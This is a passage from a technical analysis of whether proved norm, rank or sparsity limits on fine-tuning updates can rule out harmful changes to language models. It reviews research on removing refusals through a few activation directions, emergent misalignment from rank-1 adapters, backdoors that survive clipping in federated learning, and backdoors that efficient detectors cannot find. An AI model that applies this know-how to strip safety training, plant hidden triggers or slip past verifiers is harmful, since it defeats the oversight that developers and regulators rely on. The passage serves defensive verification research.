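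The harmful run has the smallest norm in the table, so a verifier that set a limit strict enough to reject it would also reject every ordinary update. The harmful run would probably also pass the 0.05 limit on each matrix, because Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers with seven large matrices in each, and a total norm of 0.071 spread evenly over them is about 0.005 per matrix. This is only one model and one short harmful run, but it is evidence against Shang and Chen's claim that attacks typically need larger updates than ordinary fine-tuning does.

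All the training that turned the raw text predictor into an assistant, including its training to refuse, amounts to an update of norm 26 (fourth row). Subtracting that update, a change of the same norm, would restore the raw model. A limit loose enough for the official update of norm 152 would therefore let a fine-tuner undo the assistant training completely.

A restrained update can also improve a model's behaviour. Latif and colleagues used a training method that pulls the weights back towards their starting values at every step. With only 30 training prompts, it made a reasoning model with 3 billion weights significantly safer, and the model largely kept its mathematical ability.

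### Certified training with clipping and noise

A norm limit does contribute to a guarantee in *CRFL* (Xie, Chen and colleagues, 2021), which protects federated learning against devices that plant a backdoor. In each round, the server combines the devices' updates, scales the model down if its norm exceeds a limit ρ, and adds Gaussian noise to every weight. The finished model classifies each input by a vote among 1,000 noisy copies of itself. *CRFL* certifies that the vote on that input would have been the same without the attack, provided that the attackers altered their training examples by less than a certain amount.

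The voting step relies on the same overlap of noisy clouds as Chen and colleagues' guarantee. Suppose 70 percent of the copies vote for the winning answer and 10 percent for the runner-up. By the formula in *CRFL*, the winner can't change if the weights move by less than about 0.8 times the standard deviation of the noise. Xie and colleagues used a standard deviation of 0.01 for voting, so this distance is 0.008.

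The norm limit keeps the poisoned and clean models from drifting far apart. After the attack, each round of clean training multiplies the bound on the difference between them by 2Φ(ρ/σ) − 1. If ρ equals σ, this factor is 0.68, and ten rounds reduce the bound to about 2 percent of its original value. If ρ is three times σ, the factor is 0.997, and ten rounds reduce the bound only to about 97 percent.

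This makes the method very hard to scale up, because ρ limits the norm of the whole model while σ is the noise in a single weight. If the two are equal in a model with 7.6 billion weights, the norm of the noise is about 87,000 times the limit on the model's norm.

The proof assumes a convex loss, which rules out neural networks with hidden layers. Xie and colleagues tested only logistic regression, on loan data and images of handwritten characters. Even with these small models, they could certify large alterations only at low accuracy. Each prediction also takes 1,000 runs of the model, and it isn't obvious how to combine the outputs by vote when each one is a paragraph of text.

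The guarantee also requires the server to do the clipping and add the noise itself. In an endpoint proof, the untrusted fine-tuner controls the training, so the verifier gets a norm limit but the guarantee's other requirements aren't met.

### Attempts to enlarge the guarantee

The radius of the smoothing guarantee is proportional to the noise a model can tolerate, which several groups have studied. Chen and colleagues trained a model the size of GPT-2 while adding noise of 0.01 to its weights. When they tested it with noise of 0.035, its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose from 3.11 to 3.52, while a normally trained model's loss rose from 3.05 to 7.41. The noise-trained model also forgot less during later fine-tuning.

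Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, add a short stage after safety training that tests the model with random changes to its weights and adjusts the most sensitive layers. They prove that, under certain assumptions, one such step reduces the average damage from noise. *Incorruptible Neural Networks* (2026) bounds how well noise tolerance carries over from training data to new data. *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) aims to reduce forgetting by pretraining towards flatter minima, and tests models with weight noise of 0.9 to 2.5 percent of each layer's norm. These results concern average damage from random noise, so they don't guarantee that behaviour holds under every weight change up to a given size, including deliberately chosen ones.

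A verifier could still put the improved averages into the smoothing formula, but this wouldn't extend the guarantee far. With p at 0.9, the guarantee falls to one half at an update size of 0.0038. Raising p to 0.99 moves that point to 0.0070, and raising it to 0.999999 moves it to 0.014, only a fifth the size of the harmful update in the table.

Increasing σ is less promising than it first looks, because the noise would be larger than typical weights. With p at 0.9, a guarantee of one half at norm 0.071 requires σ to be about 0.055. The model would have to keep working with noise three to five times as large as the median weights that Miahi and Belilovsky measured. For the larger Alpaca update, the noise would have to be more than 100 times as large.

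## Small updates that remove refusals or alter conduct

No known theorem derives a useful guarantee about behaviour from a realistic norm limit. Structural bounds could still help if harmful updates tended to be larger than harmless ones, because a limit would then catch most of the harmful ones. Shang and Chen claim in the April 2026 version of the fine-tuning integrity paper that backdoors and the removal of safety training typically need a larger norm, a higher rank or denser changes than ordinary fine-tuning. Shang and colleagues don't repeat the claim in their version, and they recommend testing the model's behaviour as well.

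Neither version tests the claim. A test would compare the sizes of harmful and harmless updates made to the same base model in the same way. Shang and colleagues built the forbidden updates in their trials artificially, to break a limit, such as a rank-16 update under a rank-8 limit, and these updates didn't have to do anything harmful. The only honest run they measured was GPT-2 fine-tuned on Wikipedia articles with LoRA adapters. The matrices without adapters changed by norms of 0.3 to 2.9, which is odd because LoRA is supposed to leave them frozen.

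Other researchers have compared harmful and harmless updates, or measured how small a harmful update can be. Most of their results go against the claim.

### Refusal and a handful of directions

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024) found that refusal in many open chat models depends on one direction in the model's activations, the vectors that pass from layer to layer. Without that direction, the model mostly stops refusing. Removing a single direction from a matrix's output is a rank-1 change to the matrix, so even a rank limit of 1 permits it.

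The norm of such a change is less extreme. A 4096 by 4096 matrix with weights of typical size 0.02 has a Frobenius norm of about 82. If the matrix acts about equally in all 4096 output directions, deleting one of them is an update of norm 82/64, or about 1.3. The 0.05 limit in one of Shang and Chen's trials would exclude that change, but the limit of 3.0 they used for GPT-2's feedforward matrices would allow it. The change is also large compared with ordinary fine-tuning, since the gentler of the two Alpaca runs in the previous section moved the weights of the whole Qwen2.5-7B model by only 0.25. So this example refutes the claim about rank but roughly fits the claim about norm.

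Later work has revised the single-direction account. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) tests removing one, three and five directions from Qwen3 models. Removing one suppressed refusal in the smaller models but not in those with 8 billion weights or more. The 8-billion-weight model answered more than half of a set of harmful requests only after at least three were removed. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) describes several refusal directions that influence one another even when at right angles, and *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) looks for separate directions for different kinds of request.

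These revisions matter for understanding refusal, but they hardly help a verifier. Deleting three or five directions from a matrix is an update of rank at most 3 or 5, respectively, which fits under the rank-8 limit that suits an ordinary LoRA adapter. That limit would start to block such edits only if refusal were spread over more than eight directions, and it would also exclude many harmless adapters with slightly higher ranks.

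Wei and colleagues (2024) traced safety behaviour to a few per cent of a model's weights and ranks. This shows that safety is fragile, but even one per cent of a 7-billion-weight model is 70 million weights. The sparsity limits in the fine-tuning integrity trials were mostly 100 or 200 changed entries. A limit that tight would rule out rewriting the whole region that Wei and colleagues identified. It would also rule out nearly all fine-tuning, honest or not, and it leaves open how much damage 200 well-chosen changes could do.

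The share of weights an update changes is also a poor sign of its intent. A LoRA update normally changes every entry of the matrices it touches, whatever the training data. The number of stored weights that stay the same depends mainly on the training method and rounding, as the earlier comparison of supervised and reinforcement learning showed.

Qi and colleagues (2023) had already reported that as few as ten harmful examples could compromise a model's safety training, and that fine-tuning on apparently benign data could erode it too. The ten-step harmful run in the previous section fits these findings well. It also counts against the claim about norm, because its update had a smaller norm than any of the ordinary updates there.

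One example changes the model's behavior while staying within a rank limit, and the other does so within a norm limit. A verifier could require both limits at once, and these examples don't show whether a single update could remove refusals while satisfying both. Nothing about the limits suggests that it couldn't, since any low-rank update can also have a small norm.

### Rank-one adapters and broad misalignment

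A model can keep refusing harmful requests and still behave badly. Betley and colleagues (2025) found that models fine-tuned to write insecure code without mentioning the flaws also gave hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment and didn't find it in models trained on secure code.

In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, Turner and colleagues (2025) showed that a single rank-1 adapter is enough to produce emergent misalignment. They also released training sets of bad medical, financial and sporting advice, with a matching set of good medical advice as a control. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) rebuilt the set-up on Qwen2.5-14B. That model has 14 billion weights, while a single rank-1 adapter on it has at most about 19,000 trained numbers (one column and one row).

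Rao and colleagues compared that adapter with a rank-32 version covering many matrices, alternating the training between risky financial advice and safe advice. Both adapters produced broad misalignment. About 40 safe examples removed it, and further bad advice didn't bring it back in the rank-1 model. But the safe answers in the training data were much longer than the risky ones, and once the researchers matched the lengths, the model could be pushed into misalignment again. They also failed to reproduce a sudden turn in the adapter's weights that Turner and colleagues had linked to the onset of misalignment.

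This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of rank, because the two adapters also had different learning rates and scaling constants. The rank-1 adapter's scaling constant was much larger, so that adapter need not have had the smaller norm. Rao and colleagues also ran a standard test of compliance with harmful requests and saw no strong change. Their misaligned models gave harmful answers to harmless questions, which an auditor who tested only refusals would miss.

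Drake and Eberstadt (2026) compare ranks more cleanly in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*. They trained adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64 on the same insecure code with the same learning rate, using Qwen2.5-32B. Each model answered eight open-ended questions that didn't mention code, 100 times each, and a second model judged the answers. The share judged both coherent and misaligned fell as the rank rose, from 10.4 percent at rank 1 to 1.3 percent at rank 64. Full fine-tuning gave 0.3 percent, about the same as training on secure code.

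This is the opposite of what Shang and Chen's claim predicts. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn a separate skill of writing insecure code, so training instead uses a general tendency towards bad behaviour that the base model already contains, whereas an adapter with more capacity can learn the narrow skill alone. The harm doesn't track how far the model's activations move either. Full fine-tuning shifted them about 1.75 times as far as the rank-1 adapter did but produced almost no misalignment.

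This does not establish a general rule that low rank is dangerous. The comparison of ranks used one random seed, and at rank 32 one of five seeds produced no more misalignment than training on secure code did. At a lower learning rate, the rank-1 adapter learned nothing. Every rank-64 adapter fitted the training data better than every rank-1 adapter, so Drake and Eberstadt attribute the trend to how far each adapter trained, not to rank alone. In the 14-billion and 7-billion-weight models, misalignment was about 2 percent or less at every rank.

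The choice of data mattered much more. When Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned the 32-billion-weight model on bad medical advice instead of insecure code, about 22 percent of its answers were misaligned. Training on good medical advice had almost no effect. A verifier who knew only that the developer had used full fine-tuning could not tell a model with 0.3 percent misaligned answers from one with 22 percent.

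The format of the training data also affects how misaligned a fine-tuned model becomes. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) rewrote bad advice as programming exercises and insecure code as requests for advice, keeping the content the same. Misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. They conclude that advice is the more potent format, but misalignment fell in both directions, so rewriting itself may weaken the data. Across 12 combinations of models and datasets, they also found that a fine-tuned model behaved worst on prompts that the base model represented as similar to the training data. A bound on an update's rank, norm or sparsity contains no information about the data's format or its similarity to a prompt.

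### Comparing the norms of harmful and harmless adapters

The results on rank leave open whether harmful updates have larger norms. Paul (2026), in *Spectral Geometry of LoRA Adapters Encodes Training Objective and Predicts Harmful Compliance*, ran an experiment that comes close to testing this, using rank-8 adapters for a Llama model with 3 billion weights. One group of adapters was trained to make the model less harmless and another to make it less helpful. Everything else was the same, including the training method and the range of training lengths.

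The two groups had the same norms at equal training lengths, but the models trained against harmlessness complied with an average of 26.6 percent of 330 harmful instructions, compared with 15.3 percent for those trained against helpfulness. Adapters trained on good answers complied with 11.2 percent, but that comparison is less exact because they used a different training method. The norm indicated how long an adapter had trained but not its training objective. Paul could tell the two groups apart perfectly from other features of the weights, such as the directions of the update.

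Research on backdoors gives the claim a little more support. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained clean and poisoned rank-16 adapters for the same classification task. In a 1.5-billion-weight model, the poisoned adapters' norms averaged 0.4 to 2.9 percent larger than the clean ones', depending on the type of matrix. The variation in norm from matrix to matrix separated all 30 poisoned adapters from the 4 clean ones. On a small Llama model, the average norm separated poisoned from clean adapters in a set of six.

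At 7 billion weights, the signal nearly disappeared, and the random seed affected the norms more than the poison did. Lelle measures separation by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen poisoned adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. The best of 19 measures of the weights reached an AUC of 0.70, and a threshold that flagged no clean adapters caught only 9 of the 19 poisoned ones.

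Even the difference found in the smaller model is too small to help set a norm limit. Shang and Chen advise a limit of two to three times the typical norm, and a poisoned adapter only 3 percent above the typical norm falls well within it. Detecting such a small difference requires clean adapters for the same task, trained with the same settings on the same base model. A verifier judging a company's secret update will rarely have these.

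In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) compared 400 benign adapters with 100 poisoned ones in each of three model families, with 2 to 3 billion weights. Of the five measures they used to tell the two groups apart, the Frobenius norm was the weakest, with an AUC of 0.57 to 0.61. A better sign was how much of an update's strength lay in its strongest direction, which was more in poisoned updates than in benign ones. Every adapter had a nominal rank of 16, but the poisoned ones behaved more like updates of lower rank, so a cap on rank would constrain the benign adapters more.

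A detector combining all five measures classified every held-out adapter correctly, but the study considered only attackers who weren't trying to evade it. The detector also needs the adapter's weights, which a zero-knowledge proof hides.

### Sizes and effects together

The table collects these results. The counts of trained numbers are calculated from the models' published dimensions. A dash means no comparable figure is available.

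| Model | Change | Rank | Numbers trained | Norm | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, under 8 billion weights | One refusal direction removed | 1 | None (one direction) | – | Refusal suppressed |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Three refusal directions removed | 3 | None (three directions) | – | Over half of harmful requests answered |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Ten steps on harmful examples | – | – | 0.071 | Safety score collapses quickly along this direction |
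| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Risky financial advice | 1 | At most 19,000 | – | Broad misalignment |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Risky financial advice | 32 | 138 million | – | Broad misalignment |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Insecure code | 1 | 8.4 million | – | 10.4% of answers misaligned |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Insecure code | 8 | 67 million | – | 7.4% misaligned |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Insecure code | 32 | 268 million | – | 5.1% misaligned |
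| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Insecure code | 64 | 537 million | – | 1.3% misaligned |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Insecure code | Full | All weights | – | 0.3% misaligned |
| Qwen2.5, 32 billion | Bad medical advice | Full | All weights | – | About 22% misaligned |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Trained against harmlessness | 8 | 2.3 million | Same as next row at equal length | 26.6% harmful compliance |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | Trained against helpfulness | 8 | 2.3 million | Same as previous row at equal length | 15.3% harmful compliance |
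| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | Poisoned classifier | 16 | 18 million | 0.4–2.9% above clean | Working backdoor |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | Poisoned classifier | 16 | 40 million | 0.1–1.6% above clean | Working backdoor |

The norm column is nearly empty, so the case against the claim is much stronger for rank than for norm. For norm, it depends on one short run, one controlled comparison in a small model and the two studies of backdoors. Researchers who train harmful adapters for other purposes could fill the column by reporting the norm of each LoRA adapter, which takes almost no time to compute.

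### When smaller changes are safer

The best case for a size limit is that it could catch accidents. Suppose a hospital fine-tunes a chat model on its own records, and an engineer forgets to stop the run over a weekend. Qi and colleagues' results suggest that this could unintentionally weaken the model's refusals, even with ordinary data. A limit on the update's norm could catch the mistake, because the norm generally grows as training continues.

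There is decent evidence that shorter training does less damage. Among Paul's adapters trained against harmlessness, for 50 to 1,000 steps, compliance with harmful requests had an almost perfect positive correlation with training length. The norm of the update also rose with training length, so within this group, models with larger updates were more harmful. Springer and colleagues' theory and Latif and colleagues' restrained training, both covered in the previous section, support the same conclusion.

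Some evidence also supports limiting rank. Drake and Eberstadt cite Biderman and colleagues (2024), who found that low-rank adapters learn less of a new task than full fine-tuning but keep more of the model's original performance. Whether that extends to safety seems to depend on the data. For example, a company that unknowingly trained Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code would have ended up with a much worse model at rank 1 than with full fine-tuning. For careless developers, then, the argument for limiting norm is stronger than that for limiting rank.

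A verifier would have to measure this correlation for the model and kind of training in question before using it. Paul's dose-response result comes from deliberately harmful training, and benign training on medical records might do less damage at the same norm, or none. The verifier would also need to set the limit close to the norm of a typical run, not at two or three times that norm.

None of this applies to an adversary, because the correlation describes the updates that people usually produce, while a valid proof can be made for any update within the limit. Suppose that 995 of 1,000 honest updates below some norm leave refusals intact. A verifier can then be fairly confident that the next honest update will too. But an attacker can look for an update like the other five, or build one that no honest developer would produce, and the proof will be just as valid.

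In Paul's experiment, harmful compliance levelled off between 1,000 and 2,000 steps while the norm kept growing, so stopping at the halfway point would have kept essentially all of the harm with a smaller update. The hostile fine-tuner in Shang and colleagues' threat model has a reason to search for the smallest update that does the most damage, while an honest developer does not.

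## Backdoors inside bounded updates

A backdoor is harder to find by testing than a loss of refusals, which shows up on many prompts. An update of very low rank is also enough to add a backdoor.

### Why a trigger needs so little rank

Suppose a fine-tuner adds a rank-1 update uvᵀ to a matrix W0, where u is a column and vᵀ is a row. When the layer receives the input x, it produces

(W0 + uvᵀ)x = W0x + (v · x)u

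The number v · x measures how far x points in the direction v. If v is (0, 0, 1), the input (2, 5, 0) gives v · x = 0, so the update leaves the layer's output unchanged. The input (2, 5, 3) gives 3, so the update adds 3u to the layer's output. If v stands for a feature that appears only in text containing the trigger, the update barely changes the layer's output on any other text.

Backdoors that arise from training also seem to depend on only a few directions. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, trained small language models to agree with a user's wrong answer only after a trigger phrase. Deleting the direction for one suspected trigger word from the first six layers cut the backdoor's success rate from 100 percent to an average of 14 percent across 17 models. Deleting a random word's direction lowered it to 65 percent.

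Even a rank limit of 1 therefore leaves room for a backdoor.

### Clipping updates in federated learning

A norm limit restricts a trigger more than a rank limit does, because the layer's extra output grows with the lengths of u and v. Norm limits have been tested against backdoors longest in federated learning. If the server averages updates from 30 devices in a round, an attacker with one device has to send an update 30 times as large as the change it wants. The server can block this by clipping, which means scaling down any update whose norm exceeds a limit.

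In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* (2018), clipping and noise strong enough to stop the backdoor also greatly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

Sun, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) got better results in *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* They simulated 3,383 users, each with about 100 images of handwritten digits, and 30 users took part in each round. In the clipping tests, one of the 30 users in each round was an attacker, who tried to make the model read 7s in certain people's handwriting as 1s. In most rounds, 90 percent of honest updates had norms below 2. Clipping updates to a norm of 3 blunted the backdoor and barely affected accuracy on the main task. Clipping at 5 blunted it only when the server also added a little random noise to the weights. Sun and colleagues warned that an attacker might find more damaging updates within the limit than those they tested.

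Clipping was less effective against backdoors in text models. In *Local and Central Differential Privacy for Robustness and Privacy in Federated Learning* (2020), clipping updates to a norm of 10 left three backdoors in a model trained on Reddit comments working 60 to 70 percent of the time. Adding noise lowered two of those rates, from 62 to 57 percent and from 60 to 55 percent. On a sentiment task, clipping to a norm of 15 left a backdoor success rate of 43 percent, or 35 percent with noise. Norms from different models aren't comparable, so it is hard to tell whether tighter limits would have worked.

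### Backdoors on rare inputs

In Sun and colleagues' tests, honest users could hold correctly labelled examples of the attacked digits, and their updates kept repairing the model. In *Attack of the Tails* (2020), Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues instead chose inputs that honest users would rarely have. One backdoor made an image classifier label Southwest Airlines planes as trucks. Another made a sentiment classifier label positive tweets about the film director Yorgos Lanthimos as negative.

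In these two tests, 10 devices took part in each round, and the attacker was among them once every ten rounds. The server clipped updates to a norm of 2 for images and 1.5 for tweets. The attacker kept its updates within the limit, and both backdoors survived, as they did against four other defences. Stronger noise could stop the plane backdoor, but it lowered the model's accuracy, especially on the rare planes. The backdoor was weaker when honest users also had correctly labelled photos of those planes, though it still worked fairly well when they held half of the photos.

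Wang and colleagues also proved a bound on how large such an update has to be. Their theorem concerns inputs that an attacker could already get misclassified by adding a perturbation of norm less than ε. Under certain assumptions, a change to a single layer makes the network misclassify k such inputs without the perturbation and leaves its output on a set of ordinary inputs unchanged. The spectral norm of the change is at most ε√k/ρ, where ρ is larger when the inputs produce more distinct activations in that layer. If ε is 0.5, k is 4 and ρ is 10, the norm is at most 0.1.

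The change in the proof also has rank at most k, so a backdoor on one input can satisfy both a rank limit of 1 and a small norm limit. The theorem covers only a small set of inputs, because its assumptions fail if the ordinary and backdoored inputs together outnumber the dimensions of the layer's input. There might be 4,096 of these dimensions. Wang and colleagues also give a lower bound on the size of the change, which rises as the vectors that reach the layer from backdoored inputs become more similar to those from ordinary inputs. This helps explain why rare inputs make better targets.

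Lycklama and colleagues, whose RoFL system enforces norm limits with zero-knowledge proofs, compared common and rare backdoor targets. In most tests, they set the limit at 1.5 times the median norm of the users' updates. The attacker was one of 30 or 40 users in a round. The table shows how often the backdoor worked.

| Attack | Handwritten digits | Photos |
|---|---|---|
| Common inputs, every round, no limit | Over 95% | Over 80% |
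| Common inputs, every round, with limit | Below 10% | Below 10% |
| Rare inputs, one round, with limit | Fails | Fails |
| Rare inputs, every round, with limit | 50% after 75 rounds | 50% after 500 rounds |
| Common inputs with an added pixel pattern, every round, with limit | Over 85 points higher than without the pattern | Over 25 points higher |

The limit had to be close to the size of honest updates. For digits, a fixed limit of 1.0 stopped the backdoor on common inputs, 10 was too loose, and 0.1 slowed honest training. The defence also depended on there being few attackers. When attackers held eight of the 30 places, the digit backdoor worked more than half the time even on common inputs.

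Lycklama and colleagues conclude that norm limits are worth having because an attacker will rarely get to take part in many rounds. This is reasonable for a service with millions of phones.

### What carries over to a fine-tuned model

Clipping works in federated learning largely because the server averages users' updates. With a limit of 3 and 30 equally weighted users, an attacker can move the shared model by at most 0.1 in a round, and honest users' later updates may reverse the change. A fine-tuner under the same limit can move the model by the full 3, and there are no honest users to reverse it. Clipping's success against one-round attacks and common inputs is therefore weak evidence that a norm limit would prevent backdoors in fine-tuning.

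An endpoint proof has an advantage over clipping because it limits the total change from the original base, while clipping lets a federated attacker send up to the limit again every round. But a backdoor doesn't need a large total change. In the digit test by Lycklama and colleagues, the limit on each user's update never exceeded 0.86. If the server weighted users equally, the attacker's contribution after 75 rounds had a norm of at most 75 × 0.86/30, or about 2.2, which is two and a half times what a single user could send in one round. For the photos, the same calculation gives 12.5 times. These are small image classifiers, so the figures don't establish a limit for a language model, but they give no reason to expect that a limit of two or three times the typical norm would keep backdoors out.

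The finding about rare inputs carries over best. Adding a pixel pattern turned common images into rare ones, and adding a secret phrase makes a common prompt rare in the same way. The attacker also doesn't need an unusual training method. Lycklama and colleagues found that, on common inputs, training on mislabelled data achieved at least 60 percent of the success rate of updates built to exploit the limit.

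Noise is harder to carry over, because an untrusted fine-tuner has no reason to add it, which is also an obstacle for CRFL's certificate.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Some backdoors could escape even an auditor who has all the weights. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the hypothetical example of a bank that hires a contractor to train a loan classifier. The classifier passes every accuracy test, but the contractor keeps a secret key to a backdoor in it. Anyone who pays for the contractor's help can get an application approved by changing a few of its digits, such as the last digits of the loan amount.

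They prove two main results, both under standard cryptographic assumptions. The first applies to any classifier. The contractor adds a component that checks the input for a hidden digital signature and changes the answer if the signature is valid. Someone who can only query the model cannot feasibly find even one input on which it differs from the original. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) point out in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that someone who reads the weights can find the component.

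The second result holds even against a detector that has the weights and the training data, but only for simple networks built on a layer of random weights. The contractor uses the agreed training algorithm and data and tampers only with the random numbers. This tampering would pass a training proof unless the proof also covered the source of the randomness. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier supply the random numbers, or that several parties generate them together.

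Later work by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, covers deeper networks. The first layer must be a frozen random matrix that compresses its input, and the remaining layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences between their inputs too much. The backdoor lets the trainer take any input and find a very different one with almost the same output, which they call a collision. Honestly trained networks of this kind also contain collisions, but nobody can feasibly find them. A dishonest trainer chooses the random matrix so that they know a collision in advance.

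Even a detector with unlimited computing power can barely tell the two kinds of network apart. If the first layer compresses n numbers to m, the detector's advantage is at most roughly √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For hundredfold compression, this bound is about 0.1, which is small but much larger than the error rates usual in cryptography.

In *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues planted a backdoor in a pretrained image classifier by adding a sparse signal to some of the weights in its final layers and covering it with Gaussian noise. On a standard set of small photos, the backdoor's trigger worked 93.5 to 99.6 percent of the time, depending on the architecture. Accuracy on clean images fell by 1.5 to about 8 percentage points. Three existing detectors did little better than guessing.

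They prove that no efficient algorithm can reliably tell the backdoored model from a clean copy that has only had noise added, if a well-studied statistical problem is as hard as researchers believe. Eggen and colleagues object that honest developers don't add such noise, so the noisy copy is an artificial comparison. Their own attack changes a single layer of a trained image classifier and needs no noise, but its undetectability is only a conjecture.

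### Whether a clean base changes the conclusion

Most of these results concern a detector that has no clean copy of the model. A structural bound gives the verifier a fixed base model to compare against, which rules out some of the constructions as published. For example, replacing a random first layer with a newly drawn one changes the weights by about 1.4 times the layer's norm. Any realistic norm limit would exclude that change, and so would freezing the layer. But whoever drew the base model's random weights could still hold a backdoor key.

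A fine-tuner can also get a similar effect with a much smaller change. In the networks that Bogdanov and colleagues study, a rank-1 update to the first layer is enough to create a collision. If the layer takes 10,000 numbers as input, the norm of the update is typically about 1 percent of the layer's norm. Anyone who could subtract the base weights would see this update immediately, but a zero-knowledge proof hides it.

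The theorem for the method of Choudhary and colleagues already accounts for the clean base. Subtracting the base from the model's weights leaves either pure noise or noise containing a signal, and telling these apart is the hard problem. Rank, norm and the number of changed entries are quick to compute from the weights. A limit on any of them that accepted the noisy clean copy and usually rejected the backdoored one would therefore be an efficient detector, which the theorem rules out.

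A verifier could respond with a tight rank limit. Independent noise in many columns has high rank, so the limit would exclude it, along with the noisy clean copy. The backdoor's signal would remain in each layer as a rank-1 update of the form uvᵀ. Without noise, an auditor with both sets of weights could find this signal. But a fine-tuner who shows only a zero-knowledge proof doesn't need the noise, because the proof already hides the weights.

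A verifier who has only the proof and can query the model is therefore in much the same position as the bank in Goldwasser and colleagues' first result. The bound might still help, since a fine-tuner would have to fit the signature checker into the base model's matrices, but the theorem doesn't give the rank or norm of that change.

### Backdoors that come from poisoned data

These constructions all set weights or random numbers directly. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that an attacker who can only poison the training data is much weaker. The model has to learn from labelled examples which inputs count as triggers, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training procedure and learn the same rule. If the rule is too hard for the defender to learn this way, the model can't learn it either, so the attack fails.

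Kaneko tested this on four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. Under the easier of two rules, a sequence was a trigger if the number in one secret position was large. With 10,000 trigger examples, the attacker's models applied this rule to new sequences with 86 to 94 percent accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85 to 93 percent accuracy. Under the harder rule, which used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, both sides scored about 50 percent, no better than guessing, although the attacker's models had memorised most of their training examples.

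The same result held for three published attacks. The attackers' accuracy averaged 86 percent and the defenders' 84 percent when the trigger was a sentence structure, 79 and 80 percent when it was a writing style, and 90 and 88 percent when it was a statistical pattern of words.

The argument is convincing, but it assumes that the defender already has representative examples of triggered inputs, which are usually hard to find. Kaneko shows that a defender with the weights can sometimes find them with an existing method that searches the model for likely triggers. When the trigger was a set of up to eight strings that all had to appear, the method produced good enough examples, though the defender often needed more of them. With ten strings, it mostly failed. Khilar, and Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026) in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, have also recovered backdoor words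 from the difference between fine-tuned and base weights, although they built backdoors that evade their methods too.

A verifier can learn little of this from an endpoint proof, because the proof hides the weights and doesn't show whether the update came from training. To know that a backdoor could have entered only through the data, the verifier would need a training proof that also covers the random numbers used in training.

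## What a proved bound adds to an audit

A structural bound rules out some things an auditor might worry about, most clearly substitution, though it doesn't rule out a backdoor. Suppose a company tells a regulator that its product is a light fine-tune of a well-studied open model, when it is really a different model. The entries of two separately trained matrices of the same shape are almost unrelated, so the difference between the matrices has full rank. For 4096 by 4096 matrices with weights of typical size 0.02, the difference has a norm of about 116. A rank limit of 8 or a norm limit of 3.0 therefore excludes the swap, as long as the company also proves that it serves the model it committed to.

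The same limits exclude extensive retraining, whatever its purpose. For example, the DeepSeek model built from Qwen2.5-Math-7B has an update of norm 359, or about 26 per matrix if spread evenly over 196 large matrices.

### How much new material fits in an update

A rank limit also caps how much new information a fine-tuner can store in a model. Shang and Chen's policy for GPT-2 allows rank 8 in each of 48 attention matrices. Each matrix is 768 by 768, so its update needs 8 × (768 + 768) = 12,288 numbers, and all 48 updates need 589,824. At 16 bits each, they take up about 1.2 megabytes.

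Training doesn't use every bit of a weight. Morris and others (2025) trained language models on random strings and found that they memorised about 3.6 bits per parameter. That figure comes from whole models, and an adapter may memorise more or less per parameter. At the same rate, the adapter here would hold about 265 kilobytes, enough for some 44,000 words of English at six bytes a word.

The cap depends on the precision of the numbers in B and A. A rank proof allows them to be any field elements, of about 32 bytes each, so a fine-tuner could in principle store 19 megabytes in the same update. A verifier who wants to limit storage has to add range proofs for B and A.

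The rest of the GPT-2 policy leaves far more room for stored data. It allows each of the 24 feedforward matrices an update of norm 3.0. If the developer multiplies weights by 2¹⁶ to turn them into integers, the fine-tuner can change every feedforward weight by any whole number from −128 to 128 and stay within the limit. That is about one byte per weight, or 57 megabytes in total, which is 48 times what the attention matrices can hold at 16 bits. A norm limit restricts storage poorly because even a narrow range contains many distinct values.

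A cap on storage would be useful if the base model's developer had deliberately left some material out of its training data, such as detailed laboratory methods, and the verifier wanted to know that nobody had put it back. A rank limit would rule out adding a large library of such documents but not a short manual, and the same rank allows more storage in a larger model. A rank-8 update to every large matrix of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5 has about 20 million numbers, which could store about 9 megabytes at 3.6 bits each.

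A backdoor needs almost no storage. The trigger in most of Lelle's experiments is a 24-character citation, and the output is one six-letter word. Together they take 30 bytes, so 265 kilobytes can hold almost 9,000 rules of that length.

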